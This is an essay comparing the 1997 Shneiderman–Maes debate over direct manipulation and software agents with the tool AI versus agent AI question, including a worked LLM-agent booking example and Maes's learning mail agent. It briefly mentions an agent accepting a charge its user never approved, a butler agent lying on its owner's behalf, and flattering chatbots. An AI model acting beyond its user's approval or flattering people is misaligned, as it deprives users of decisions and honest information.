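# What the 1990s debates over software agents teach about tool AI and agent AI

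## Two debates about letting software act for people

A person can use a computer by choosing each step and checking its result, or by handing the task to a program that chooses the steps. In the 1990s, researchers in human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers, argued over which approach should shape everyday software. Since 2012, researchers in AI safety, who study how to keep powerful AI systems from doing serious harm, have had a similar argument over whether such systems should only advise people or also act. The older argument is relevant again because companies now sell programs that write code, book appointments and send messages for their users.

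### Direct manipulation

Direct manipulation is an interface style in which the user acts on visible objects through quick, small, reversible steps and sees each result at once. Dragging a file's icon into a folder is a familiar example. Before graphical screens spread, users moved a file by typing a command, and had to remember the command's name, the order of its parts and the exact name of the file. They also edited text by typing commands, in line editors that displayed one line of the document at a time.

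The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman (1981), in *Direct manipulation*, presented the style as a way to give novices powerful functions without complex syntax or a long list of commands. He later reduced it to three conditions, in *Direct Manipulation for Comprehensible, Predictable and Controllable User Interfaces*:

1. The objects and actions of interest stay in view.
2. The user points, drags or presses labelled buttons instead of typing complex syntax.
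3. Operations are fast, small and reversible, and the user sees their effect immediately.

In a public debate, published as a transcript in *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997), Shneiderman defined "immediately" as a tenth of a second for every action.

Visible objects spare the user's memory and rule out some errors. Hutchins observes in *Direct Manipulation Interfaces* that a user can mistype a file name but can't point at an object that does not exist. Reversibility lets people learn by trying things, and quick feedback lets them notice a wrong step before they build on it. The drawback of direct manipulation is that a person has to take every step, so someone with five hundred messages to sort has to make five hundred decisions, however good the display is.

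In *Direct manipulation*, a sidebar to a history of the Xerox Star, an early graphical office computer, Johnson and Roberts suggested that the style also leads users to think of a computer as a tool, while interfaces that use ordinary language lead them to think of it as an assistant or agent. They wondered which users would come to prefer.

### From the soft robot to the digital butler

The idea of the computer as an assistant is older than the Star. Alan Kay, who had helped develop graphical interfaces at Xerox, traced it in a 1984 *Scientific American* article to the artificial intelligence pioneers John McCarthy and Oliver Selfridge. They had imagined a program that would accept a goal, work out the necessary operations and ask for advice when it got stuck. Kay called it a "soft robot" inside the computer's world.

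Apple depicted such a program in *Knowledge Navigator*, a five-minute video that its chief executive, John Sculley, showed at a higher-education conference in October 1987. In the video, a professor arrives at work, checks messages, does some research and calls a colleague in Brazil. The professor does much of this by talking to the program, which appears as a bow-tied man on a tablet screen. *Apple's Knowledge Navigator concept video (1987)*, by the software developer Simon Willison (2024), gives the character's name as Phil. Willison came upon the video while arguing about whether "agent" means anything useful.

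Nobody had built Phil, the agent in the video. Hugh Dubberly, the video's creative director, recalled that the team had six weeks and about $60,000 (Dubberly Design Office, 2007). Phil talks partly because, without a conversation, the professor would have sat in silence, pointing at a screen for no obvious reason. Bud Colligan, who paid for the video out of a marketing budget, says in *How the Knowledge Navigator Video Came About* (Dubberly Design Office) that it had nothing to do with Apple's product strategy. Kay did not work directly on this first video, but *Making Knowledge Navigator* (Dubberly, 2024) puts Kay's ideas at its core. Commenting on the series of videos that followed, Kay said the main question was "is this the way we want to use technology?"

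Nicholas Negroponte, a co-founder of the MIT Media Lab, supplied the other famous image. In a 1994 column for *Wired*, which Elon University keeps in a database of predictions, he described an "interface agent" that would read every newspaper, follow every broadcast and put together a personal summary. His book *Being Digital* (1995) compared the ideal interface to a well-trained English butler. In the passage Elon records, the butler answers the phone, recognises the callers, picks the right moment to interrupt and may tell a white lie on the employer's behalf. This is a large step from summarising the news, because a butler who lies to callers is acting in the employer's name rather than just giving the employer something to read.

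Pattie Maes, also at the Media Lab, built working programs of this kind. In the 1990s they were usually called interface agents, meaning programs that learn a user's habits and perform tasks for that user, sometimes unprompted. Maes preferred "software agent", and in the exchange with Shneiderman she listed four ways such an agent differed from the ordinary software of the day. It is personalised, because it holds a record of one user's habits, preferences and interests. It is proactive, because it can point out something relevant that the user never asked about. It is long-running, so it keeps working while the user does other things. It is also adaptive, so it follows the user's interests as they change. Maes said that most agents had neither a face nor a voice.

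The user delegates to such a program, handing over a task together with some of the choices about how to do it. This differs from older kinds of automation such as a macro, which replays recorded keystrokes and leaves every decision to the person who recorded them. Because an agent makes some of the decisions, the outcome may differ from what the person would have done. Agent researchers accepted this openly. One of them, in remarks from 1995 that Elon University preserves, said that a task given to someone else "will never be done quite the way you want", and that delegation was still the only way to cope with the amount of work people had.

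In *Intelligent Software Agents vs. User-Controlled Direct Manipulation* (Maes, Shneiderman and Miller, 1997), Maes argued that direct manipulation would have to give way to some form of delegation, because computers did nothing until someone gave them detailed instructions, and untrained people faced more and more software. Shneiderman disagreed, and the two debated the question at two conferences that year.

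### How an LLM agent works

Maes has since said, in an interview that Masters of Scale published, that her group was "a little bit too early". In *Predicting the AI Interface 30 Years Ago*, the usability researcher Jakob Nielsen (2026) offers a reason based on his own mistaken forecasts. In the 1990s, he and others assumed that people would have to label and structure information before a program could act on it intelligently. Large language models removed that requirement. These programs learn from enormous amounts of text to predict how a text continues, and they can work with web pages and documents that nobody has labeled or structured.

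An LLM agent is a large language model that repeatedly chooses actions, carries them out through software and reads the results. A parent might ask one to move Thursday's dental appointment to next week, outside school hours.

The software around the model first assembles a text containing the developer's standing instructions, the parent's request and a description of the available actions, such as reading the calendar, opening a web page or sending an email. The model continues this text with a request, in a fixed format, to read next week's calendar. The model cannot open the calendar itself. The software recognises the request, fetches the entries and adds them to the text. The model then continues the longer text with its next request, to open the dentist's booking page.

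The page offers Tuesday at ten and Wednesday at half past four. Tuesday falls in school hours, so the model sends the software a request to select Wednesday. The page then shows a £20 charge for late changes, which the parent never mentioned. The model may check with the parent or accept the charge and continue, depending on its training, the developer's instructions and whether the developer has built in an approval step, where the system stops until a person allows a proposed action. If the parent agrees, the model's next request confirms the booking and another corrects the calendar. The loop ends when the model produces an ordinary message that requests no further action.

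In this example, the ability to act comes from the surrounding software and the accounts the parent has let it use. Without them, the same model could only have suggested a time. The parent saw only the original request, one question about money and a closing message, while someone making the change by direct manipulation would have seen every page.

In late 2026 people delegate much more than appointments. Nielsen lists research reports, errands in a web browser and code refactoring, which means reorganising a program without changing what it does. Agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

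Dhanoa, Wolter and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Visualization*, trace the tension between a program's freedom and its user's control back to the 1997 debate, and think the debate still shapes the design of interactive systems. Henry Lieberman, who built one of the agents in Maes's laboratory, helped organise a workshop on the same theme. In the workshop's announcement, *MIND (Mixed-Initiative Next-gen Design)*, Dinakar, Lieberman and Wu (2025) argue that better algorithms alone will not make language models predictable and transparent, and that designers will have to combine agents with direct manipulation.

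### Tool AI and agent AI

The AI safety debate distinguishes tool AI from agent AI. Tool AI works out and displays answers or plans, leaving a person to decide and act. Agent AI carries out the actions it selects. If asked about the dentist, a tool would list the two free times, recommend Wednesday, mention the fee and stop. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made the distinction prominent in 2012 by proposing tools as a safer route to powerful AI.

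Direct manipulation and tool AI both leave the final act to a person, but they differ in how much the person sees beforehand. A user who drags a file watches each small step, while a user who receives a finished plan from a tool AI may know nothing about how the system arrived at it and makes only the final decision. Shneiderman worried that users would feel anxious and lose their sense of responsibility, whereas safety researchers were concerned with systems more capable than their users and with actions that nobody could undo. Direct manipulation depends on undo, but following a tool AI's advice may have effects that can't be reversed.

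### Four meanings of "agent"

Some of the disagreement in both debates comes from the word "agent" itself. *Designing Agents as if People Mattered*, which Thomas Erickson wrote at Apple, separates two meanings that people often confuse. An agent can be a program that notices events, interprets them and responds without direct human control, or it can be a program portrayed as a person or an animal. Erickson gives the example of an energy system that switched off the lights in an Apple building one Saturday evening. A six-year-old asked her father who had done it, and when she heard that it was the computer, she asked whether he had done it. The system was an agent only in the first sense, since it acted without anyone's command but had no face or name.

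Erickson's first meaning needs dividing again now that software can spend money, which leaves four things that "agent" can mean.

A program may have a human-like persona, as Phil does. An ordinary chatbot can have one too, even though it can't do anything beyond the conversation.

A software agent may take the initiative. Lieberman's agent Letizia explored the links from the page its user was reading and pointed out pages that matched the user's interests. The user decided whether to visit them.

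A software agent may have authority to act, meaning both the permission and the technical means. Maes's group built a marketplace called Kasbah in which a student could tell an agent to sell a second-hand CD, ask $12 at first, go no lower than $9 and finish within two months. The agent then haggled on the student's behalf.

Finally, it may pursue goals, meaning that it selects actions for the sake of an outcome and tries another route when one fails. The lights in Erickson's story went off after a set interval, and the system had no further plan when someone switched them back on. An LLM agent that finds the dentist's booking page broken may email the surgery instead. Kasbah's agents also had goals, but these were limited to prices and dates.

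The 1990s debate was mostly about persona, initiative and authority, while the AI safety debate is mostly about authority and goals. Arguments about authority are therefore the most likely to carry over. Objections to cartoon assistants have little bearing on a program that has no persona but can empty a bank account, and researchers in 1997 had few systems that would look for a way around an obstacle.

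Four questions need to be answered with evidence. The first is whether people can supervise what they delegate well enough to stop a bad action before it takes effect. Shneiderman complained that agent designs rarely let anyone monitor the agent's performance, and an approval step helps only if the person approving understands the proposal. The second is whether people trust these systems as much as the systems deserve, since this affects both how useful a tool's advice is and how safe it is to let an agent act freely. The third is who is responsible for an agent's action when the user set the task, a company built the system and neither chose that action. The fourth is whether the distinction between tools and agents holds at all, if a developer can turn a tool into an agent by connecting it to a mailbox.

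## The case for keeping the user in control

Shneiderman and Maes debated twice in early 1997. The first debate was in January at IUI 97, a conference on intelligent user interfaces. The second was in March at CHI 97 in Atlanta, the main conference on human-computer interaction, where the organisers expected about 2,500 people. The CHI press release, *Software Agents Hotly Debated at Conference on Computers and Human Factors* (CHI 97, 1997), said that successful agents were still very rare, so the two were arguing largely about what designers should build next. The magazine *Interactions* printed excerpts at the end of the year.

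Shneiderman told the audience that responsibility would be the central issue, and most of what he said about screens and sliders led up to that point.

### From visible actions to responsibility

Actions in direct manipulation are visible and reversible, so users soon learn what each one does and can predict what the next will do. This lets them work towards a goal and undo mistakes, which is what Shneiderman meant by control. Users who have this control can accept responsibility for the outcome and take some pride in it.

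On this view, interface agents cause trouble because users can't easily predict what they will do. A user who drags a file into the wrong folder sees it land there and drags it back. If an agent files documents according to its model of the user's habits, the user has to notice that a file has moved, work out why, and guess whether it will happen again. In his 1997 paper on direct manipulation, Shneiderman wrote that even occasional surprises of this kind put people off a system, because they become anxious about the next change and may not know how to reverse the last one. In an early objection to approval steps, he granted that the program could ask first but thought the interruptions would annoy users and break their concentration.

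Shneiderman's evidence was thin in places. He pointed to pilots who switch off automatic systems and to people who don't trust themselves to program a video recorder. He also discussed Eager, a program by Allen Cypher that watched people work in HyperCard, Apple's software for building linked cards of text and pictures. When Eager recognised two similar sequences of actions, a small smiling cat appeared and offered to carry out the rest. Cypher tried it on seven people. Shneiderman found its success on two tasks encouraging, but noted that the approach had proved hard to generalise.

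The step from control to responsibility is weaker than the earlier ones. Users who can predict a system's behaviour can answer for the result, but they may still blame the computer. In *Beyond Intelligent Machines*, Shneiderman (1993) quoted newspaper headlines such as "Victims of Computer Error Go Hungry". People were already blaming computers when hardly anyone had used an interface agent, so human-like software was at most part of the cause.

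Shneiderman still favored automation, as long as users specified it themselves through macros, style sheets, scheduled jobs and rules for filtering mail. A good system would let them run part of a procedure, halt it, and undo any damage they had not foreseen. He objected to programs that infer what the user wants, and doubted that vague statements of a goal would usually be enough. That doubt has not held up well, since LLM agents now routinely act on loosely worded requests. But even a clear request can leave something out, as in the dentist example, where the parent did not mention a late fee.

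Maes replied that some jobs are not worth doing oneself, however good the controls. She told the audience that she wouldn't fix her car's engine even if she had a perfect interface for doing it. She also rejected the idea that using an agent means giving up all control. A car owner tells the mechanic what to repair and leaves the details to the mechanic, provided the work is reasonably good and saves time. In the transcript by Shneiderman and Maes, she adds that users must understand what the agent does and its limits, and must never feel out of control.

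The comparison with a mechanic works best when the owner can judge the result without following the repair, as when a car that wouldn't start now starts. But badly fitted brakes may seem fine until the driver has to stop suddenly, when it is too late to question the repair. Maes was mostly concerned with less serious mistakes, such as an agent recommending a web page that its user didn't want.

### What the demonstrations showed

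Shneiderman's first video was of FilmFinder, which displayed about 1,500 films as coloured dots. A dot's position showed the film's year and its popularity in video shops, and its colour represented the type of film. Users could drag a slider to remove long films, press a button to keep only dramas, or zoom in on recent hits. The display updated within 100 milliseconds. Titles appeared once fewer than 25 films remained, and clicking one brought up a description and the cast.

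A general-purpose version of the same software plotted the records of 4,700 young offenders, aged 10 to 19, by age and by the number of days a juvenile justice department took to decide on a treatment plan. The department's rules allowed 25 days, and far more cases than it had expected exceeded that limit. The plot also showed some yellow lines, which the researchers took for a bug. When they clicked on the points in these lines, they found young people from one county who had all arrived on the same day, charged with narcotics possession. The police had carried out drug raids, and the department had put everyone on treatment plans together.

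Shneiderman said it would be hard to program an agent to anticipate everything the eye can pick up in a tenth of a second. The juvenile cases show that an overview can answer questions nobody had thought to ask, but they show little about agents, because nobody gave an agent the same records. An audience member called the demonstrations "entirely beside the point", since people who build agents want good displays too, and asked for examples of agents doing harm. Shneiderman answered that words such as "agent", "smart" and "intelligent" mislead designers, who then leave out important parts of the interface.

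He had come closer to a comparison in a study he described in 1993. Eighteen people used HomeFinder, a map of houses for sale with sliders for price and number of bedrooms, and Q&A, a commercial program that accepted database questions in ordinary English. HomeFinder was more effective. But Q&A only looked things up when asked and had no authority to act, so the result is evidence against the language software of the time more than against delegation.

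Maes thought that she and Shneiderman were working on different problems. His users were mostly professionals with well-organised databases, while hers had little training and were trying to find things on the web, where nobody had arranged the information along two axes. She saw agents as a complement to direct manipulation, and proposed adding one to FilmFinder. It would watch which films a user looked at and highlight the parts of the display most likely to interest them. The user could still search by hand. Maes said an agent could never predict every film she might like, so she would still need the sliders.

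Someone could now ask an LLM agent to search those 4,700 records for late decisions and odd clusters, so Shneiderman's remark about the limits of programming is out of date. His point about understanding has held up better. A manager who reads the agent's report learns only what the report includes, while one using the display can click on a strange yellow line and examine the cases behind it.

### Human-like interfaces and adaptation "below the table"

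Shneiderman thought that giving a program a human face or personality misleads its designers, deceives its users and makes them more anxious. He thought it also makes the program harder to predict, since a user who sees a butler on the screen may expect a butler's judgement, and that it takes away the user's sense of accomplishment by crediting "some magical agent". The failed products he listed included chatty bank machines, a postal kiosk called Postal Buddy, and Microsoft's Bob, an interface with cartoon characters that was meant to be friendly. These failures fit his view but don't prove it, because a product can fail for many reasons.

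Maes did not defend the faces. In his rebuttal, Shneiderman read out an older passage in which she had imagined agents as "living entities on the screen", and said that there were two Pattie Maeses and he preferred the new one. She replied that he was quoting from her group's separate work on characters in virtual worlds, and agreed that in the most successful interfaces so far the agents were "pretty much invisible".

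An audience member asked Shneiderman and Maes about speech, citing Stanford research that found people can't help treating a talking computer as a person. Shneiderman predicted that speech would remain useful mainly for disabled people and for those whose hands or eyes were busy, because speaking a command takes up short-term memory that pointing leaves free. Maes largely agreed. She had not used speech in her own research, mainly because the systems often failed to understand her accent, and she wanted it only where people's hands were busy or to supplement pointing. Looking back on the debates in *Human Centered AI*, Shneiderman (2021) still regarded human-like robots as novelties but acknowledged that voice interfaces had succeeded with consumers.

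Shneiderman conceded what he called "half a point" over Firefly, a recommendation service that Maes had co-founded. Firefly used collaborative filtering, which suggests things that people with similar tastes have liked. He could find no mention of agents on its website, only a pleasant interface that people operated by clicking. He therefore distinguished the interface, which has to be predictable, from what happens "below the table", where programs may adapt as long as the user's predictions still hold. For instance, when someone saves a file, the computer may compress it and scatter the pieces across the disk, but the file opens as before. Similarly, a car engine adjusts to the temperature and the fuel mixture while the driver just turns the key.

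Shneiderman's own camera shows how much this depends on the user. During the CHI debate, Maes suggested that its autofocus was a sort of agent. A colleague, Alan Wexelblat, was photographing the event with it, and most of the pictures came out blurred because the camera focused on whatever lay in a narrow area at the centre of the frame, which was a poster behind the speakers. Shneiderman could allow for this area because he knew about it, but Wexelblat did not know it was there.

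The concession fits programs that vary how they carry out a command whose result the user already has in mind, but it is harder to apply to programs that decide what the result will be. There is no single correct list of recommended films, but a poor one does the user little harm. An LLM agent that accepts a booking charge on its own makes a decision "below the table" that its user would have wanted to see.

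One questioner suggested that any unexpected behaviour by the software was a step down a slippery slope towards agents. Shneiderman, who admitted he was "sort of not answering", said he favoured automation that made people more productive while preserving their sense of control and their "responsibility, responsibility, responsibility".

### Lanier on people who simplify themselves

Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, objected more broadly. His *Agents of Alienation* (1995) called the idea of intelligent agents "both wrong and evil", chiefly because of what people do to themselves to make an agent look clever.

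In his account, people first defer to a program because they have heard that it is smart and autonomous. They begin to think of it as a person, much as a child does with a teddy bear, and then of themselves as something like the computer. Without noticing, they limit themselves to the categories the software can represent. An agent makes this worse because it keeps a model of its user, and the user drifts towards behaviour that fits the model. For example, someone who likes Balinese ritual gets offers about travel in general, sees little else, and so appears to confirm the profile.

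Lanier's example was the Newton, Apple's handheld computer. He thought its owners contorted themselves to take simple notes and favoured tasks that happened to fit its database, such as "Call Mom!" He also thought agents spoil the feedback designers need, because people can tell when a tool is bad but make allowances for a quirky assistant.

Lanier considered the obvious reply that users could be allowed to read and edit the profile. "Of course that would satisfy me!" he wrote, but he thought there would then be no agent left. In his view, an agent is a way of using a program without taking responsibility for understanding it. Once the user took that responsibility, the program would stop being an agent, even if its capabilities stayed the same. Maes also wanted users to be able to see the model, according to a slide that Shneiderman quoted with approval, but she still called such programs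 agents, so to that extent she and Lanier disagreed only about the word "agent".

They really disagreed over what people lose by delegating. Maes accepted that she would never learn about cars if she didn't fix her own. She said that was fine as long as she could always call a motoring association, because she wanted to learn other things. In a later interview with Edge, a website that publishes conversations with scientists, she recalled that she had already debated Lanier on *HotWired*. When the interviewer raised the charge that agents make people less human, she said that the word "agent" was meant to stress delegation, which always carries "a certain risk" (Edge).

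Her answer suits car repair, where people know which skill they are giving up. Lanier was worried about taste and judgement, which a person needs to notice that an agent's choices have become too narrow. But he measured nothing, and his account rests largely on watching Newton owners. There is now some evidence that software can change its users in ways they don't notice. Shneiderman (2026), in *155th NOTE on Human-Centered AI*, pointed to research by Myra Cheng and colleagues, who found that people who used flattering chatbots became more convinced they were right and less willing to apologise or repair a relationship. But flattery is not the cause Lanier described, so the finding doesn't test his sequence of steps.

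### Autonomy without control over every detail

Lanier treated any surrender of autonomy as a loss, and Shneiderman wanted users to see every step. Batya Friedman, a computer scientist, and Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher, asked which kinds of control matter to a person. Their *User Autonomy* (1996), the announcement of a workshop at CHI 96, defined autonomy as the capability to act on one's own decisions, guided by one's own reasons, desires and goals.

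They described a colleague, whom they called Jim, who had welcomed video-conferencing into his office. The technology was excellent, but after the first session he discovered that neither the camera nor the microphone had an off switch. He attached an index card to the camera that he could flip down over the lens, and sewed a small felt bag to muffle the microphone. Jim did not need to control how the equipment sent his picture, but he did need to decide when anyone could see or hear him.

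The next year, Friedman and Nissenbaum's *Software Agents and User Autonomy* applied the idea to programs that act for people, and distinguished autonomy from control over every detail. Friedman, Kahn and Borning (2003) cite that paper in *Value Sensitive Design* when they define autonomy as the ability to decide, plan and act in ways that people believe will serve their goals. By this definition, handing over a task can increase someone's autonomy, so long as the person sets the goal and can take the task back. A mail filter that sorts well can still reduce its user's autonomy if the user cannot find out why a message disappeared.

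Adding more points of control doesn't always help. Friedman and her co-authors give the example of a web browser setting that asks the user to accept or decline each cookie, the small file a website uses to recognise a returning visitor. Asking each time upholds the user's right to consent, but it is such a nuisance that the setting is largely unusable.

This is a firmer basis for partial control than Maes's example of the mechanic, because the user's own goals determine what to hand over. Designers still have a hard problem, since neither they nor the user can always tell beforehand which details will matter.

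### High automation with high control

More than twenty years after the debates, Shneiderman recast his position in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020). He argued against a widely used ten-level scale of automation that Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank had published in 1978. At the lowest level, the computer offers no help. At level five it carries out a suggestion if the human approves, at level six it gives the human a limited time to veto the action, and at level ten it ignores the human. A single scale implies that every increase in automation reduces human control. Shneiderman replaced it with two scales, which give four combinations.

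| | Low automation | High automation |
|---|---|---|
| **High human control** | Playing the piano, riding a bicycle | Digital cameras |
| **Low human control** | Clocks, mousetraps, land mines | Airbags, pacemakers |

Shneiderman usually recommended combining high human control with high automation. He made exceptions for airbags, which have to open before anyone could give approval, and for playing the piano, which people do for the pleasure of doing it themselves. He warned against excessive automation, citing the flight-control software on the Boeing 737 MAX, which relied on a single sensor. Its designers believed it could not fail, so the user manual didn't mention it and pilots weren't trained to override it. Two crashes killed 346 people. He also warned that excessive human control lets people make deadly mistakes, and he approved of ignition locks that stop drunk drivers from starting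 their cars. In the 1997 debates he had said little about protecting users from themselves.

The camera with the troublesome autofocus now became one of Shneiderman's favourite examples. In *Ensuring Human Control over AI-Infused Systems*, Shneiderman (2022) used the term "shared control" for the way the camera and photographer divide the work. The photographer chooses the composition and the moment, the camera sets the aperture and focus, and the photographer can override the focus. Shneiderman also wrote of "time frames of control". For example, a thermostat runs the heating from minute to minute, while the householder sets the temperature for the day. NASA's Mars rovers steer around obstacles by themselves, while controllers on Earth deal with equipment failures and decide where the rovers should explore.

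These examples show that automation and control can coexist, partly because the meaning of "control" has broadened. In 1997 it meant seeing the result of every action within a tenth of a second. By 2022 it included an airline manager's weekly decision about maintenance. This is much closer to Maes's car owner, who decides what needs repair and leaves the work to the mechanic. The thermostat's owner can also turn the heating up when the house feels too cold, usually before any harm is done. Slower control is less useful when damage comes quickly. *Human-controllable AI*, a 2025 paper that applies the framework, gives the example of trading programs that could destabilise a market before their human supervisors can react.

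The camera and the thermostat also have narrow, familiar jobs. In the 2020 paper, Shneiderman said complex and poorly understood tasks needed high control and high automation too, but he placed them at "the research frontier". The framework therefore describes a goal for the tasks people now give to LLM agents, but doesn't show that designers know how to reach it.

Shneiderman has not accepted the idea of the computer as a colleague. In 2021 he wrote that both sides of the 1997 debate had value, but that it was dangerous to start a design from machine autonomy. He expected the future to belong to "supertools", powerful devices that people direct, such as surgical equipment and the control rooms for the rovers. He also wanted automated systems to have the equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder, so that people could study failures and near misses.

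He returned to the subject in a keynote on March 23, 2026, at a conference on how people search for information, and described the talk in his note a week later. He thinks computers are still tools or supertools, and that the word "agent" has encouraged people to think of them as human. The information scientist Chirag Shah, who had corresponded with him before the talk, agreed that they were tools but thought that "just a tool" understated the stakes. Shah wrote that a hammer doesn't change what its users believe they know or weaken their motivation to learn.

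Shneiderman's proposal for chatbots was a compromise with the natural-language interfaces he had once dismissed. The user would begin with an ordinary written request, and a control panel would then show the possible goals, styles, tones and formats. He noted that ChatGPT had 25 built-in styles that most users didn't know about. The AI could set defaults and make recommendations, and the user could change them with buttons and sliders. He believed this would lead people to take on more ambitious tasks, but he reported no test of it. Shah suggested a competition to find a search interface that measurably improves learning.

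The panel gives users more control over what they ask for and the form of the answer, but it doesn't let them follow what a program does during hours of work for them. In the talk, Shneiderman had discussed the search researcher Ryen White's optimism about agents. White wrote to him afterwards that questions of control were especially interesting now that AI was beginning to handle long-running, complex tasks.

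## The case for delegating to agents

Maes's replies to Shneiderman and Lanier were meant to show that people could delegate to agents without much harm. Her positive case for delegation was that people would soon have no alternative. In the debate, she compared the computers of 1997 with those of twenty years earlier, when researchers had invented the prevailing style of interaction. She argued that the information on computers, the people using them and the amount of work had all changed since then.

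### Why people would have to delegate

The older computer usually had one user, who had put every file in its place. It held a limited amount, and its contents changed only when the user changed them. Maes expected the web browser to become almost everyone's main interface within about a year. The screen would then show a network that strangers constantly added to and rearranged, where a page might disappear from one day to the next. In the transcript by Shneiderman and Maes, she says that nobody could visualise the web, because so many people had built it and it had no structure.

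Most computer users had once been professionals, but the market was now growing among consumers who couldn't program their video recorders. In *Intelligent Software*, Maes joked that exploiting a computer still seemed to require "the training of a supersonic test pilot". In her 1994 article *Agents that Reduce Work and Information Overload*, she partly blamed direct manipulation, arguing that it becomes a heavier burden as news, mail and entertainment move onto computers.

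People also had more tasks than they could attend to. Maes pointed out that many in the audience already gave work to students and assistants because they were overloaded, even though they could have done it themselves. Software could supply "extra eyes" to watch for things of interest and "extra hands" for tasks people had no time for. In *Intelligent Software*, she predicted that almost anyone would have the kind of support staff that only a privileged few then had.

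These reasons support different kinds of help. A changing network needs monitoring, but a program that only raised alerts could do that. Untrained users might do just as well with simpler controls, which was Shneiderman's answer. Overload is the best reason for letting software act, because every alert gives a busy person one more thing to deal with.

Maes distinguished her users from Shneiderman's professionals. Her users were on the web for a couple of hours a week, sometimes for a task they would rarely repeat, so they had little reason to learn an elaborate display. She told Edge that she had spent a month or two finding out which car to buy, what a particular Saab cost the dealer and which dealerships around Boston sold it. She thought it was a shame that the next buyer could not benefit from that work.

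### How the learning agent worked

An agent that acts for someone has to know what that person would want. Users of some commercial mail programs supplied this knowledge by writing rules, such as one that forwarded every message containing the word "meeting" to an assistant. They had to notice that a rule would help, write it, and revise it when their habits changed. AI researchers instead tried to build in knowledge of the task and the user. UCEgo, a program that advised people on the Unix operating system, needed a large store of facts about Unix, and little of such work can be reused for another agent. Maes thought people might also struggle to trust an agent that somebody else had instructed.

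Maes's alternative was an agent that learned by watching its user. In *Learning Interface Agents*, Maes and Kozierok (1993) set two conditions for this to work, both of which sorting mail meets. The user had to repeat actions often enough for the agent to find a pattern. Habits also had to differ between users, because otherwise a programmer could write down the pattern once for everybody.

The agent handled each message in five steps:

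1. It stored every situation together with what the user did. For mail, the description included the sender, the recipients, the keywords in the subject line, and whether the user had read or answered the message.
2. When a new message arrived, the agent measured its distance from each stored one. A feature such as the sender counted for more if it had been a good guide to the user's actions so far.
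3. It took the closest cases, five in the researchers' tests, and gave each action a score by adding up 1 ÷ distance for the cases in which the user had chosen that action. It predicted the action with the highest score.
4. It calculated its confidence in the prediction, on a scale from 0 to 1.
5. It compared this confidence with two thresholds that the user had set. Above the "tell-me" threshold, it suggested the action. Above the higher "do-it" threshold, it acted without asking and added the action to a report that the user could read later. Below both, it left the message to the user.

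Confidence rises when there are close precedents that agree, and falls when the user did something else in a similar case:

confidence = (1 − (a ÷ p) ÷ (b ÷ q)) × (p + q) ÷ 5

Here *a* is the distance to the closest case with the predicted action, and *p* is the number of nearby cases with that action. The variables *b* and *q* are the corresponding distance and number for cases in which the user did something else. A negative result counts as zero.

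Suppose the treasurer of a sports club sends a message headed "November accounts", and the agent finds these five closest messages in its memory. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Remembered message | What the user did | Distance | 1 ÷ distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treasurer, "October accounts" | Filed under Accounts | 0.4 | 2.5 |
| Treasurer, "Unpaid invoice" | Filed under Accounts | 0.5 | 2.0 |
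| Treasurer, "Lunch on Friday?" | Deleted | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Treasurer, "Receipts" | Filed under Accounts | 0.8 | 1.25 |
| Secretary, "Accounts for the AGM" | Filed under Accounts | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Filing scores 6.75 and deleting scores 2, so the agent predicts filing. Its confidence is (1 − (0.4 ÷ 4) ÷ (0.5 ÷ 1)) × 5 ÷ 5, or 0.8. If the user has set the thresholds for filing at 0.3 and 0.7, the agent files the message without asking. Each action has its own thresholds, so users can require more confidence for actions that are harder to reverse. If the do-it threshold for deleting were 0.95, an agent with a confidence of 0.8 in deleting a message could only suggest it.

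The same agent would have had lower confidence in its first week. If its memory held only two messages, both close matches that the user had filed, nothing would contradict the prediction, so the first part of the formula would be 1. The second part would be 2 ÷ 5, giving a confidence of 0.4, which is enough only for a suggestion.

This slow start was meant to build trust. Maes and Kozierok agreed with Shneiderman that an agent that was "very sophisticated, qualified and autonomous" from the start would make users feel they had lost control. An agent that improved gradually would give them time to learn how it made decisions, and it could explain a suggestion by showing similar earlier messages. Users could correct it when it was wrong, or teach it in advance by dragging a made-up message, blank except for the sender's name, into the right folder. Brandeis University's *Agents*, a set of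 lecture notes on the 1994 article, also lists asking other agents for advice as a way for an agent to learn.

### What the tests found

The evidence that this worked was encouraging but limited. In *A Learning Interface Agent for Scheduling Meetings*, Kozierok and Maes (1992) tested seven calendar agents on an invented research group of a professor, her director and six students. They gave each person a timetable and preferences, made up several months of meeting requests, and chose each person's responses to fit. The agents then had to predict those responses.

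The first five predictions were essentially random. After that, mistakes became much rarer, confidence in correct predictions began to rise, and confidence in wrong ones stayed low. The last result matters most for delegation, since a do-it threshold protects the user only if the agent's confidence is low when it is wrong. The researchers also asked the agents twice to find a time for the whole group to meet. Both times, the agents found one that everybody could accept. The second meeting time was inconvenient for two people, but a check by hand found nothing better.

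Simulated users, whose answers follow from assigned preferences, are easier to predict than real colleagues, and Maes and Kozierok expected real users' inconsistencies to slow the learning. They had started trying the calendar agent in their own office but had no figures yet. They had tested the mail agent only with simulated users. They wrote that it learned to sort messages into folders and to mark those that needed a reply, but gave no error rate.

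In *Interactive Interface Agents as Recommender Systems*, Fleming and Cohen (1998) identified a weakness in how the design handled conflicting habits. In their example, an agent has learned to file messages from David Fleming in one folder and messages about the hockey pool in another. When David Fleming writes about the hockey pool, the folders score 2.272 and 2.201. The agent prefers the first with very low confidence, so it probably does nothing, and the user has to notice that the message is still there. Fleming and Cohen wanted the agent to ask a question in such cases.

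Better evidence that agents help overloaded and inexperienced people came later, from Carnegie Mellon University's RADAR system. In *Agent-Assisted Task Management that Reduces Email Overload*, Faulring, Myers and colleagues gave novices more email than they could easily handle. Those with help from the agents scored 37% better overall and made a quarter as many errors. The agents found the tasks in the messages, put them in a to-do list and suggested an order for doing them, so the result supports Maes's "extra eyes" more directly than her "extra hands".

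### Letizia, Firefly and Kasbah

Maes's group tried delegation in other settings, giving agents different amounts of authority. Letizia, Lieberman's browsing agent, had very little. It inferred its user's interests from keywords that recurred in the pages they visited. If someone who had read a lot about scuba diving opened an entertainment site, Letizia might point them to the site's pages about diving in Florida. The user could glance at a poor suggestion and ignore it.

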